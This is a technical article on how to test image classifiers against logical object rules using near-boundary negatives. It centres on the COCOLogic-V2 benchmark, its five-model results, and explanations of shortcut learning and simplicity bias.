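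By the stricter Clopper-Pearson method, the lower end of the interval reaches 90 per cent after 36 correct answers in a row, and 99 per cent after nearly 370. Fewer photographs can be enough to show failure. If a classifier gets all 19 pictures with both a dog and a car wrong, the interval for its accuracy on such pictures runs from 0 to 18 per cent, which is enough to conclude that it usually gets them wrong.

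Averaging over types makes the problem worse, because it gives a type with three photographs the same weight as one with hundreds. Surf Trip has 1,175 test photographs of people without a surfboard, and one mistake among them lowers the rule's near-boundary accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. One mistake on a type with three photographs lowers it by 8.3 points.

### What a perfect score establishes

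Suppose there are plenty of photographs of every type and the classifier gets them all right. Gardner and colleagues hold that contrast sets can give only negative evidence. A failure shows that the model's boundary is in the wrong place, but success can't show that it is in the right place, because nobody can label every input near a pivot. This is true in general, but a perfect score can establish more if the tester already knows something about the classifier.

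Logicians and learning theorists have studied how many labeled examples it takes to single out one rule from a class of possible rules. *Modal Fragments* (Bezhanishvili, ten Cate and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule "p and q" as an example. If the possible rules are limited to those that join concepts with "and", three examples are enough: a positive one where p and q are both true, a negative one where only p is true, and a negative one where only q is true. For rules of this kind over n concepts, n + 1 examples are always enough.

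If any rule over n binary concepts is possible, identifying the true one requires testing all 2ⁿ combinations, because if one were left out, some rival rule would differ from the true one only on that combination. With 20 concepts, there are more than a million combinations.

Monotone rules fall between these extremes. A rule is monotone if adding an object never turns a positive into a negative. The traffic light rule is monotone, but "either dog or car" is not, because adding a car to a picture of a dog makes the picture a negative. A classifier can be monotone in the same sense.

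Two kinds of combination matter here. A minimal positive is one that becomes negative if any of its objects is missing, such as a traffic light and a bus with nothing else. A maximal negative is one that becomes positive as soon as any missing object appears. Every maximal negative is therefore a near-boundary negative, though the reverse does not hold. If the rule and the classifier are both monotone, and the classifier is right on every minimal positive and every maximal negative, then it is right on every combination. The proof has two halves:

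1. Take any positive and remove objects one at a time, for as long as it stays positive. The result is a minimal positive, which the classifier accepts. Putting the objects back cannot turn this yes into a no, so the classifier also accepts the original.
2. Take any negative and add objects one at a time, for as long as it stays negative. The result is a maximal negative, which the classifier rejects. If the classifier had accepted the original, adding objects could not have turned that yes into a no. So it rejects the original.

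The test needs both minimal positives and maximal negatives, because a classifier that always answers yes is right on every minimal positive, and one that always answers no is right on every maximal negative. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) notes that either list alone is enough to specify a monotone rule completely, but testing whether a classifier has learned the rule takes both.

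For the rule that requires three concepts, the only minimal positive has all three, and the maximal negatives are the three combinations with exactly two. These four combinations cover 2.8 per cent of the pictures in the frequency example. They are enough to determine whether a monotone classifier follows the rule, so the tester could discard the other 97.2 per cent.

The traffic light rule has five such combinations out of sixteen. The minimal positives are a traffic light with a bicycle, with a bus, and with a train. The maximal negatives are a traffic light alone, and a bicycle, bus and train together without a traffic light. *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2017) reports a 1995 proof by Anthony, Brightwell and Shawe-Taylor that when a monotone rule adds one new concept at a time with "and" or "or", and uses each concept once,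 n concepts always give n + 1 such combinations, which is five here. Other monotone rules can have more, such as "at least two of these four objects", which has ten.

### Objects outside the rule

The proof assumes that the list of concepts contains everything the classifier responds to. A classifier could accept every picture the traffic light rule accepts, and also any picture with a bus, cars and pedestrians. This classifier is monotone and correctly rejects a picture of a bus in an empty depot, but it wrongly accepts a picture of a bus in a busy street without a traffic light.

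Bezhanishvili and colleagues make the same point with "p and q". Once "or" is allowed, the three examples identify the rule only if p and q are the only concepts. If there is a third concept, r, then "(p and q) or r" also fits all three examples, because r is false in each.

An ideal maximal negative would therefore contain every object that might influence the classifier except a traffic light. No photograph contains all of them, but a crowded street comes much closer than the train in open country. Similarly, the best minimal positives are bare scenes, such as a road with only one bus and one traffic light.

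Steinmann and colleagues warn that near-boundary types do not cover such shortcuts. Their example is a model that uses water to predict Surf Trip. COCO's annotators did not mark water as an object, so flipping literals cannot produce a type that tests for it. A tester who suspects this shortcut would have to look for beach photographs of surfers and boards that break the rule, and for photographs taken on dry land that satisfy it.

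### Why far negatives are still needed

One can check that some classifiers are monotone. The second stage of a concept bottleneck model, for example, may add up a weight for each concept the first stage finds and answer yes if the total is above a threshold. If no weight is negative, adding a concept can never lower the total. This guarantee covers only the second stage, since the first might stop recognising a bus when a car appears in front of it. An ordinary network that works directly from pixels usually has no such guarantee.

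A classifier can be right on every positive and every near-boundary negative and still have low balanced accuracy. Suppose it accepts pictures with all three concepts and pictures with none of them. The pictures with none make up 72.9 per cent of all pictures, and wrongly accepting them lowers its balanced accuracy to 63.5 per cent. A network trained only on positives and near-boundary negatives could behave this way, because nothing in its training would determine how it classifies a far negative such as a kitchen. A modest number of far negatives is enough to detect a failure this large.

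The rules are often not monotone either. Only one of the ten in COCOLogic-V2, the traffic light rule, is monotone. Empty Seat requires a couch or chair and no person. It and Herd Alone become monotone if "no person" counts as a concept whose presence can help make a picture positive. The other seven rules involve "exactly", "either or" or a comparison of counts, so adding an object can make one picture positive and another negative.

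For a rule with few concepts, such as "either dog or car" or Double Serving, the tester can cover every combination. This soon becomes impractical for larger rules. Badhera, Purohit and Taruna (2012), in *Fault Based Techniques for Testing Boolean Expressions*, mention conditions in flight software with 30 or more parts, which would mean over a billion combinations.

Software testers deal with this by limiting the mistakes they expect to find. George Mason University's *Help Page for the Minimal MUMCUT Coverage Web Application* describes a tool that combines near false points with cases in which exactly one alternative of the rule is true. The resulting tests always catch nine kinds of single mistake, including a missing literal, an added literal and a missing alternative. Near false points alone can miss the last two, which make a program reject too much. If a program contains two mistakes,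 the tests are certain to catch all but six of the 81 possible pairings of the nine kinds. These guarantees hold even if the rule isn't monotone, but only for programs one or two small edits away from the correct rule.

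## Ten logical rules tested on COCO photographs

A flaw in an earlier dataset by the same group led to COCOLogic-V2. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) introduced that earlier dataset, COCOLogic, which sorts COCO photographs into ten classes, each with its own rule about objects. The class Breakfast Guests, for example, requires a bowl and at least one dog, cat, horse, cow or sheep. Steinmann and colleagues later found that a bowl alone was enough to predict this class, so a classifier could do well on it while ignoring the animals.

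The cause is probably that the group kept only photographs that satisfy exactly one of the ten rules. A photograph of a bowl on a kitchen counter, with no animal, seat or vehicle in view, satisfies none, so they discarded it. Yet it is one literal away from Breakfast Guests and would have shown a classifier that the animal matters. Bowls without animals could stay in the dataset only if the picture fitted another class, mostly as part of a dining room, which a classifier can identify from the chairs. The selection also removed many positives, such as pictures of a dog beside its bowl, because these usually also satisfy the rule "dog or car, but not both".

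The classes also vary widely in size. The largest, a couch or chair with a person, has 8,252 photographs, while Breakfast Guests has 169 and the smallest class has 24. The five smallest classes make up 2.3 per cent of the dataset. The group scored models by plain accuracy, which was 58.8 per cent for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 68.8 per cent for its own version, which also computes concepts for each detected object. If the test photographs have the same class proportions as the whole dataset, getting every Breakfast Guests picture wrong would lower a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

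Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, avoided the problem of unequal class sizes by turning the ten classes into ten yes-or-no tasks and using balanced accuracy. For one vision-language model, InternVL3-8B, balanced accuracy rose from 71.5 to 81.0 per cent when a program search chose the rule instead of the model. But balanced accuracy alone can't show whether such a gain comes from negatives close to the rule or from easier ones.

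### Rules and photographs in the new version

In COCOLogic-V2, each photograph has ten yes-or-no labels, one per rule, and may satisfy several rules or none. A photograph with a bowl but no animal therefore no longer has to belong to another class to be included in the dataset. Four rules are close or identical to rules in the first version: Either Dog or Car, Empty Seat, Single Mode Traffic and Personal Transport.

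| Kind of condition | Rule | What a positive contains | Test photographs in the smallest near-boundary type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Signal and Ride | a traffic light, and a bicycle, bus or train | 117 |
| Presence and absence | Double Serving | exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza | 16 |
| Presence and absence | Either Dog or Car | a dog or a car, but not both | 19 |
| Presence and absence | Empty Seat | a couch or chair, and no person | 90 |
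| Presence and absence | Single Mode Traffic | exactly one of bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus | 3 |
| Presence and absence | Personal Transport | a person, and a bicycle or a car but not both | 20 |
| Minimum count and absence | Herd Alone | at least two cows, two elephants or two sheep, and no person | 8 |
| Exact count | Three of a Kind | exactly three bowls or exactly three cups | 33 |
| Comparison of counts | Car Majority | more cars than trucks, with at least one of each | 37 |
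| Comparison of counts | Surf Trip | as many people as surfboards, with at least one of each | 3 |

Steinmann and colleagues first sampled positives for every variant, then near-boundary negatives for every type found by flipping literals or changing counts, and finally other COCO photographs to keep the overall mix close to COCO's. This gave 25,000 training photographs and 3,500 test photographs. Five of the near-boundary types have exactly 500 training photographs, which suggests that the researchers aimed for 500 per type where COCO had enough. The test photographs come from COCO's validation set, which has only 5,000 pictures, so the test set has far fewer examples of the rare types.

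The training set therefore also contains near-boundary negatives, each labeled "no". For Signal and Ride, they outnumber the positives by roughly three to one. Either Dog or Car has 481 training photographs with both a dog and a car, compared with 4,616 positives. A few types are rare, such as a surfboard without a person, which has 38. But for most rules, a model that accepts near-boundary negatives in the test was trained on hundreds of counterexamples.

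### Results for five models

Each model learned all ten rules together. Steinmann and colleagues set aside a random tenth of the training photographs to choose settings such as the learning rate, then trained each model five times from different random starts.

ResNet-50 works directly from the pixels. The other four models in the table below are concept bottleneck models, which differ in where their concepts come from and how the second stage combines them. Mask R-CNN is an object detector, so it can supply counts as well as names. CLIP scores how well a picture fits a piece of text, in this case the name of each COCO object category. Oracle concepts are the correct annotations, used in place of predicted concepts. A linear second stage computes a weighted sum of the concepts, while a multilayer predictor is a small network that can combine them in more complicated ways.

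| Model | Balanced accuracy (%) | Near-boundary accuracy (%) | Accuracy on positive variants (%) | Mean of near-boundary and positive accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.8 | 40.5 | 86.5 | 64 |
| CLIP, multilayer predictor | 86.5 | 27.1 | 92.2 | 60 |
| Mask R-CNN, multilayer predictor | 92.1 | 48.5 | 92.9 | 71 |
| Oracle concepts, linear predictor | 94.0 | 44.1 | 96.0 | 70 |
| Oracle concepts, multilayer predictor | 99.6 | 94.3 | 99.6 | 97 |

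The last column averages the two before it, so any random guesser gets 50 per cent there.

Four of the five models reject fewer than half of the near-boundary negatives, averaged over types. The CLIP model accepts about 73 per cent of them, while random guessing would accept 50 per cent. An error rate this far above chance means that the model systematically accepts these pictures because of some feature they share with the positives.

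The model's balanced accuracy and accuracy on positives imply that it rejects about 81 per cent of all negatives (2 × 86.5 − 92.2), so its mistakes are concentrated near the rule's boundary. It accepts 92 per cent of positives and 73 per cent of near-boundary negatives, which puts it above 50 in the last column and shows that it has learned a little about the missing conditions.

### What each comparison isolates

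The two oracle models receive the same correct concepts, were trained on the same set, and differ only in the second stage. The model with a linear second stage rejects 44.1 per cent of near-boundary negatives, and the one with a multilayer second stage rejects 94.3 per cent. Neither errors in recognising concepts nor a shortage of examples can explain this difference.

A weighted sum can't express several of the rules. For Either Dog or Car, suppose a dog adds *a* to the total, a car adds *b*, and the model answers yes when the total exceeds a threshold *t*.

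1. A picture with neither has a total of 0 and must be rejected, so t is at least 0.
2. A dog alone and a car alone must both be accepted, so a and b are each greater than t.
3. The total for a picture with both is a + b, which is more than 2t and therefore more than t. The model has to accept it.

The linear model fails on "exactly three cups" for a similar reason. Each extra cup moves the total by the same amount in the same direction, so no threshold accepts three cups but rejects both two and four. Balanced accuracy barely reflects these failures. The linear model scores 94.0 per cent, only 5.6 points below the multilayer model.

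The multilayer oracle result also shows that the training photographs contain enough information to learn nearly all of the rules, given correct concepts and a suitable predictor. Without this check, low scores on the benchmark might only mean that the training labels fit too many rival rules. Unlike any image model, though, the oracle gets its concepts from the same annotations as the test labels, so an annotator's mistake never counts against it.

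Replacing the oracle with Mask R-CNN, while keeping a multilayer predictor, isolates the effect of imperfect perception. Near-boundary accuracy falls from 94.3 to 48.5 per cent, while accuracy on positives falls by less than seven points. But the detector was trained on COCO, as *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* notes, and COCOLogic-V2 draws its training photographs from COCO's training set. The detector is probably more accurate on photographs it was trained on than on new ones. If so, the predictor learned from more accurate concepts than it received in the test, and some of the fall comes from that mismatch.

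The CLIP and Mask R-CNN models have the same kind of second stage and are within a point of each other on positives, but the CLIP model is 21 points worse on near-boundary negatives. This is likely because a detector has to find each object, whereas CLIP scores the picture as a whole. A street scene may fit the words "traffic light" well even if it doesn't contain one.

ResNet-50 and the CLIP model have almost identical balanced accuracy, at 86.8 and 86.5 per cent. But ResNet-50's rejection rate for near-boundary negatives is 13 points higher, and its acceptance rate for positives is about 6 points lower. The comparison does not support the idea that forcing a model to classify through named concepts will, by itself, bring it closer to the rule.

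### Differences between rules

Overall accuracy on a rule poorly predicts near-boundary accuracy on that rule. The models have their highest overall accuracy on Surf Trip and Herd Alone, but their near-boundary accuracy on both is around what Steinmann and colleagues call random guessing.

A classifier could also get such a score by accepting any picture with both a person and a surfboard, without comparing their numbers. It would correctly reject pictures with a person but no surfboard, or a surfboard but no person, and wrongly accept pictures with unequal numbers of the two. It would therefore be right on two of the four near-boundary types, for a near-boundary accuracy of 50 per cent. Its balanced accuracy would be about 99 per cent, because only 45 test photographs show both but in unequal numbers.

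Herd Alone works the same way. Three of its six types show a single animal with no person, and the other three show a herd with a person. A classifier that checks only for people gets 50 per cent, and so does one that checks only the count. So a score near 50 per cent on either rule may well come from a model that has reliably learned half of it.

Empty Seat has the best near-boundary accuracy of the ten rules. Steinmann and colleagues find this reasonable because a model can separate the rule's near-boundary types from the positives by identifying a person. That is true of two of the three types, a couch with a person and a chair with a person. The third type has no couch, chair or person, so recognising people doesn't help with it. It is probably easy because it includes giraffes, empty beaches and most other pictures without people, few of which look like a room with a sofa. A classifier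 that accepted every image with a couch or chair, whether or not it also showed a person, would still get a third of the near-boundary score from this type.

Four rules depend on the number of objects: Herd Alone, Three of a Kind, Car Majority and Surf Trip. Steinmann and colleagues found that the detector-based models did not do much better than the others on these rules, although a detector that can count should have a clear advantage. They attribute this to noise in the counts.

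Suppose that a detector finds each cup with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others, and never reports a cup that isn't there. It counts three cups correctly 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). When there are four cups, it reports exactly three 29 per cent of the time, and a predictor that applied the rule perfectly to these counts would still wrongly accept those pictures. Missed cups affect the detection of presence much less, since with three cups the detector misses all of them only once in a thousand pictures.

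*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* had already found a hint of this on the earlier dataset, the first COCOLogic. The group tried several ways of combining the concepts of the detected objects. With up to three objects per picture, adding up the strength of each concept gave 68.8 per cent accuracy, and also including explicit counts lowered this to 61.8 per cent. The group blamed overfitting, meaning that the second stage had fitted accidents of the training photographs. Raising the limit from three objects to ten also reduced accuracy, which they attributed to faulty and duplicate detections. However, most rules in that dataset depended only on whether objects were present or absent, so the result is weak evidence about rules that require counting.

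### Can so few photographs support the conclusion?

Steinmann and colleagues conclude that models tend to separate positives from far negatives well but fail on near-boundary negatives. Some weaknesses in the test set could undermine this conclusion.

One limitation is that thirteen of the forty near-boundary types across the ten rules have fewer than 20 test photographs each. Together these thirteen types have about 140 photographs, but they determine between a quarter and a third of the overall near-boundary score, depending on whether one averages over rules first or directly over types. Training each model five times doesn't solve this problem, because all five runs are tested on the same photographs.

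In the worst case, where every answer on a near-boundary negative is as unpredictable as a coin toss, the resulting error in the overall near-boundary score would be roughly three to four points either way at the usual 95 per cent level. The scores of the CLIP model (27.1), the Mask R-CNN model (48.5) and the multilayer oracle (94.3) differ by far more than this. The gap between the Mask R-CNN model and the linear oracle (44.1) is too small to mean much.

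Scores for single rules are less certain. By the same calculation, the near-boundary score is uncertain by about 20 points either way for Surf Trip and about 12 for Herd Alone. The main conclusion still holds, but ranking the rules by near-boundary accuracy would require more photographs.

Another weakness is that the training counts for Either Dog or Car in the table of sample counts add up to 118,287, not 25,000. The test counts have the same problem and add up to 5,000. These sums are the sizes of COCO's own training and validation sets.

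The count for "neither" is probably wrong. The table gives 113,190 in training and 4,307 in the test, but if the other three counts are right, it should be 19,903 and 2,807. In the documentation that Steinmann and colleagues released with the dataset, the lists of photographs for each rule date from before they reduced COCO to the final selection, which may explain the error. The mistake makes little difference to the scores, since this type counts for half of the rule's near-boundary score however many photographs it has.

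The test-set counts for Personal Transport and Surf Trip are also inconsistent. Both rules divide all the photographs that contain a person into four groups, so their totals should match, but the Personal Transport groups add up to 1,924 photographs and the Surf Trip groups to 1,317. If both rows are meant to describe the same 3,500 photographs, at least one must be wrong, so it is best to treat all the counts as approximate. The released files include the object counts and near-boundary type of every photograph, so anyone can recount the groups.

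### Water and surfboards

Steinmann and colleagues warn that a model may use water as a shortcut to predict Surf Trip. The harm depends on how the model uses it. A model that accepts every picture with water would probably do badly on photographs with more people than surfboards, since most of them presumably show the sea. The near-boundary score would reveal this, though only through 42 test photographs. A model that compares the numbers correctly but also requires water would pass all four near-boundary types. It would fail only on positives without water, such as two surfers carrying two boards across a car park. The test set has only 97 positives, and unless many of them show no water, the model's score on positives would also stay high.

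### Availability and replication

The paper appeared in June 2026. Steinmann and colleagues have released the annotations under an open licence, and users download the photographs separately from COCO. They promise to make the code public once a journal or conference accepts the paper, and the documentation refers to a code repository. In July 2026, the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, linked to the dataset but not to any trained models.

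COCOLogic-V2 seems to have no later version and no replication by another group so far. The experiment by Wüst and colleagues isn't an outside replication, because it used the first COCOLogic and some of its authors also worked on COCOLogic-V2. An outside group could start by publishing accuracy for each of the forty types, which would require no new photographs.

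## Why training stops at a coarse separation

A small network given correct concepts learned nearly all ten rules of COCOLogic-V2, so the training photographs contain information that the other models failed to use. A classifier could learn only a coarse separation of positives from far negatives for at least five reasons, and several can apply to the same model.

### Rare cases and the average loss

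Most classifiers learn by reducing cross-entropy loss. The loss on each training picture is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label, and training adjusts the classifier to lower the average loss over all pictures. The loss is 0 if the classifier is certain of the correct label, 0.69 if it gives both labels a probability of 50 per cent, and 2.3 if it gives the correct label a probability of 10 per cent.

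If the training set has no near-boundary negatives, the loss does not depend on how the classifier treats them. For Signal and Ride, the traffic light rule, eight of the sixteen combinations of concepts are near-boundary. A classifier that is right on the other eight can answer yes or no on each near-boundary combination, so 2⁸ = 256 functions have the same training loss, and only one of them is the rule.

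If near-boundary negatives are rare, learning the rule lowers the loss only slightly more than learning a coarse separation. The training set for Either Dog or Car has 4,616 positives, 481 photographs with both a dog and a car, and 19,903 with neither (after correcting the apparent error in the published table). The table below compares three classifiers, each giving the best possible probabilities for the distinctions it makes.

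| What the classifier distinguishes | Probability it gives to "yes" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 18.5% for every picture | 0.478 |
| whether there is a dog or a car | 90.6% if there is, 0% if not | 0.064 |
| the full rule | 100% for positives, 0% for negatives | 0 |

Learning "dog or car" removes 87 per cent of the initial loss, and learning to reject pictures that contain both removes only the other 13 per cent. Those pictures nevertheless determine half of the near-boundary score.

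Training could in principle reduce the remaining loss, but the gradient provides only a weak signal for doing so. The gradient describes how the loss changes with each weight, and the algorithm averages it over many pictures before adjusting the weights. With cross-entropy, each picture pushes the classifier's score up or down by the difference between the correct label (1 or 0) and the predicted probability. At a predicted probability of 90.6 per cent, each positive pushes the score up by 0.094, and each picture with both a dog and a car pushes it down by 0.906. The 4,616 small pushes and the 481 large ones each add up to about 436, so they cancel on any feature that is equally common in the two groups, and only features that separate the groups can reduce the loss further.

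*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) argues that gradient descent, the standard training method, favours changes that help many examples at once. It illustrates this with four training examples that each have one feature of their own and one that all four share. The average gradient is four times as strong for the shared feature, so the model mainly learns that feature, which also works on a fifth example outside the training set. Without the shared feature, the model fits each example separately and learns nothing about the fifth.

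A network could also fit the 481 photographs case by case, perhaps by recognising a particular sofa or number plate. This would lower its training loss without teaching it the rule. Steinmann and colleagues used early stopping, which usually ends training once results on set-aside pictures stop improving. If a network had begun to memorise individual photographs, early stopping would probably have ended training before the network learned the missing condition.

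Rarity can't explain every failure, though. For Signal and Ride, the training set has 734 photographs of a bus with a traffic light and 1,227 of a bus without one, so a classifier that accepted every bus would be wrong more often than right. A classifier has less need to learn the vehicle condition, because roughly 1,450 photographs with a traffic light also show one of the three vehicles and only 616 show none. If rarity were the main problem, models would wrongly accept traffic lights without vehicles more often than buses without traffic lights. Separate scores for each near-boundary type would show whether they do.

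### Rules that a weighted sum cannot express

Some classifiers can't represent the rule even with unlimited examples. A linear predictor can't express Either Dog or Car, because if it rejects a picture with neither and accepts a picture with only a dog and a picture with only a car, it also accepts a picture with both.

The same argument rules out three other rules in COCOLogic-V2. For Double Serving, which requires exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza, let s be the weighted total for a picture. For any choice of weights:

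s(bottle and cup) + s(bottle and pizza) = s(bottle only) + s(all three)

The rule requires both totals on the left to exceed the threshold and neither total on the right to exceed it, which is impossible if the two sides are equal. Single Mode Traffic fails on any two of its vehicles, and Personal Transport fails on a bicycle and a car when all four pictures include a person.

Exact counts fail too, because the total for three cups is halfway between the totals for two and four. More generally, a weighted sum of counts can't accept a picture whose counts lie exactly halfway between those of two pictures it rejects, and it can't reject one that lies halfway between two it accepts. This rules out the remaining counting rules:

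- Car Majority accepts two cars and one truck. This is halfway between two cars with no truck and two cars with two trucks, both of which it rejects.
- Surf Trip accepts two people with two surfboards. This is halfway between one person with three boards and three people with one board, both of which it rejects.
- Herd Alone rejects one cow with one elephant. This is halfway between two cows and two elephants, both of which it accepts.

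A weighted sum can express the remaining two rules, Empty Seat and Signal and Ride, if its inputs record only whether each object is present. For Empty Seat, a couch and a chair could each be worth 1 point and a person −2, and the answer would be yes when the total is above 0. For Signal and Ride, a traffic light could be worth 3 points and each kind of vehicle 1 point, and the answer would be yes when the total is above 3. A linear predictor that receives only presences, or only counts, can therefore express at most two of the ten rules.

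A more capable predictor helps little unless the concepts are correct. With correct concepts, replacing the linear second stage with a multilayer one adds 50 points of near-boundary accuracy. With concepts from the Mask R-CNN detector, Steinmann and colleagues found a gain of only 6.5 points, from 42.0 to 48.5 per cent. The gain was about 2 points with a ResNet-50 trained to predict the concepts, and with CLIP, accuracy fell by 1 point.

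Steinmann and colleagues also tested Deep Concept Reasoner, whose second stage is built from logical rules and should in principle suit the task. It rejected 48.5 per cent of near-boundary negatives but accepted only 76.6 per cent of positives, and both scores varied widely between training runs. The researchers attribute this to noisy perception and the large number of concepts.

### Simplicity bias

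A network that could represent the rule may still learn something simpler, because standard training tends to produce simple functions. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. It often helps, since a simple function that fits the training data is more likely to work on new data than a list of memorised cases, but it does harm when the simple function is a shortcut.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they knew exactly how simple each feature was. In the simplest kind of feature, a single cut separates all positives from all negatives. In a more complex kind, positives and negatives alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. Each example in one dataset had one simple feature and 49 five-band features, and any one of the 50 was enough to determine the label.

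The researchers tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex features had no effect on their answers, even in a version with 249 of them. But the networks could learn the complex features, because they reached 100 per cent accuracy when the researchers removed the simple one.

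Shah and colleagues repeated the test with images that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. All four standard networks they trained, including ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when given only the photographs.

Their experiment with an unreliable simple feature is closer to the situation in COCOLogic-V2. This feature could give the correct label for only 95 per cent of examples, while each of the complex features, now with seven bands, could give it for all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature. They scored between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent on the training data but only about 94 to 95 per cent on new data, so they had apparently memorised many of the training examples for which the simple feature gave the wrong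 label. A classifier could likewise fit its near-boundary training photographs and still fail on new ones.

These datasets are artificial. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature, so researchers have demonstrated extreme simplicity bias mainly on data where features are easy to define. The result is not inevitable even on such data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the images of digits and vehicles and reports finding networks that use the vehicle photograph.

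### When a network gives up the simpler feature

The number of training examples can determine which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the cheapest description of the labels. The cost of a candidate model p, in bits, is

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the cost of describing the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average extra cost per label because the model's predictions are imperfect. In practice they estimate L(p) from how many examples a network needs to learn the feature. A simple shortcut has a low L and a high D, and the correct rule has a high L and a low D. The rule therefore becomes cheaper once

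N > (L_rule − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_rule)

They tested this on coloured handwritten digits, which the networks had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. Colour was easier to learn than shape but predicted the label less reliably. As predicted, networks trained on little data relied on colour, and those trained on more data relied on shape. Across all the experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the real networks switched gradually rather than all at once.

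More data did not always help. In other experiments, each image also carried one of many small watermarks. These predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but would be useless on images from other sources. Networks trained on enough data learned the watermarks and relied less on the shape.

For Either Dog or Car, the remaining loss of 0.064 per picture adds up to about 2,300 bits over 25,000 pictures. On this theory, a network would learn to reject pictures with both a dog and a car only if doing so added less than 2,300 bits to the description of the model. If the training set had 48 such pictures instead of 481, the limit would be about 390 bits. One would have to measure how many bits the rule actually adds for photographs, which would be harder than for coloured digits because the relevant features are less neatly separable.

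In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) studied parity, which extends "either but not both" to more inputs. The answer is yes if an odd number of certain bits are 1. In one experiment, each example had five weak features that each matched the label 60 per cent of the time, and one strong feature that always matched it. All six were parities, but in the hardest cases the weak ones used fewer bits than the strong one. Paren trained multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of stacked layers) and Transformers, the design behind most language models. With 8,000 examples, both usually failed to use the strong feature properly once it had ten or more bits.

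But Paren also found limits to this bias. With only two features, the weaker of which matched the label 85 per cent of the time, both kinds of network learned to use the better feature when they had at least 80,000 examples. Those features had between 6 and 12 bits, while "dog or car, but not both" is a parity of two bits, which is much easier. This is consistent with the success of the multilayer model that had correct concepts, and it suggests that the hard part for image models is mostly extracting the concepts from pixels rather than the logic.

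### Features that are easy to extract

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is how often it indicates the correct label, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They gave each example a core feature that was 90 per cent predictive and a less predictive shortcut, which they amplified to make it more available. They then compared how much a network relied on the shortcut with how much the best possible statistical classifier would.

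Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer relied too much on the amplified shortcut. With enough amplification, they relied on it more than on the more predictive core feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and almost absent in linear ones.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for a simplified nonlinear network. It compares the two features by multiplying each one's availability by μ, a measure of its predictivity. The value of μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90 per cent of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85 per cent of the time. Under the approximations used in the proof, the less predictive feature therefore has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as available as the other.

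A feature's size in an image affects how available it is. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape indicated the label. The network relied more on the circle as they made it larger relative to the square. When the difference in size was large enough, the network relied more on the circle than on the square even when the square was more predictive.

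A network may learn "busy street" before "traffic light" because the street covers most of a photograph, while a traffic light usually covers a tiny part of it. Rules that require an object to be absent may be harder still, because a missing object has no pixels of its own. To learn Empty Seat, for example, a network has to learn that a person of any size, anywhere in the picture, makes the picture a negative example.

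The two properties are hard to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability increases with its correlation with the correct label. A network that relies on a common background may do so because the background is easy to extract, because it predicts the label well, or for both reasons.

### Shortcut learning from scenes

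In shortcut learning, training produces a classifier that relies on a shortcut. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) traces this to the training objective, which is only to minimise error, so a network will learn any feature that reduces error. Scenes provide many such features because objects tend to occur together. For example, city streets often contain both buses and traffic lights, and surfboards are often found near water.

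The Waterbirds dataset lets researchers measure this effect. The task is to tell water birds from land birds, and the background, water or land, usually matches the bird. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on versions of the dataset in which the bird predicted the label 99 per cent of the time and the background predicted it to varying degrees. As the background became more predictive, accuracy fell sharply on pictures where bird and background disagreed, such as a water bird on land. The best possible classifier would have been far less sensitive to the background.

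Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background, or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on pictures where the bird and background didn't match. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that weakening the context makes the network rely more on the bird.

However, relying on context isn't always a mistake. Suppose that 80 per cent of busy streets with a bus have a traffic light, and that a network detects a light in 70 per cent of the pictures that have one and in 10 per cent of those that don't. When it detects nothing, the probability that there is a light is still

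(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 57 per cent

Under these assumptions, answering yes is right more often than answering no, even though the network has found no traffic light. The network will then accept every bus in a busy street, including those without a light. So a classifier can fail on this kind of near-boundary negative because it is making the best use of imperfect perception.

This explanation is less convincing for COCOLogic-V2, where only about 37 per cent of the training photographs with a bus also show a traffic light. With the same detection rates, a bus photograph in which no light was detected would have only a 17 per cent chance of containing one, so the better answer would be no.

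*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines one feature as a shortcut with respect to another if the model wrongly relies on it in examples where the two conflict. An image of a bus in a busy street with no traffic light is such an example, because the scene suggests a yes even though the correct answer under the rule is no.

### Correct labels from wrong concepts

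A designer might try to avoid these problems by building the rule into the model. In a neuro-symbolic model of this kind, a network predicts the concepts, and a fixed logical layer computes the label from them. Training cannot change the rule, but the network may still learn the wrong concepts.

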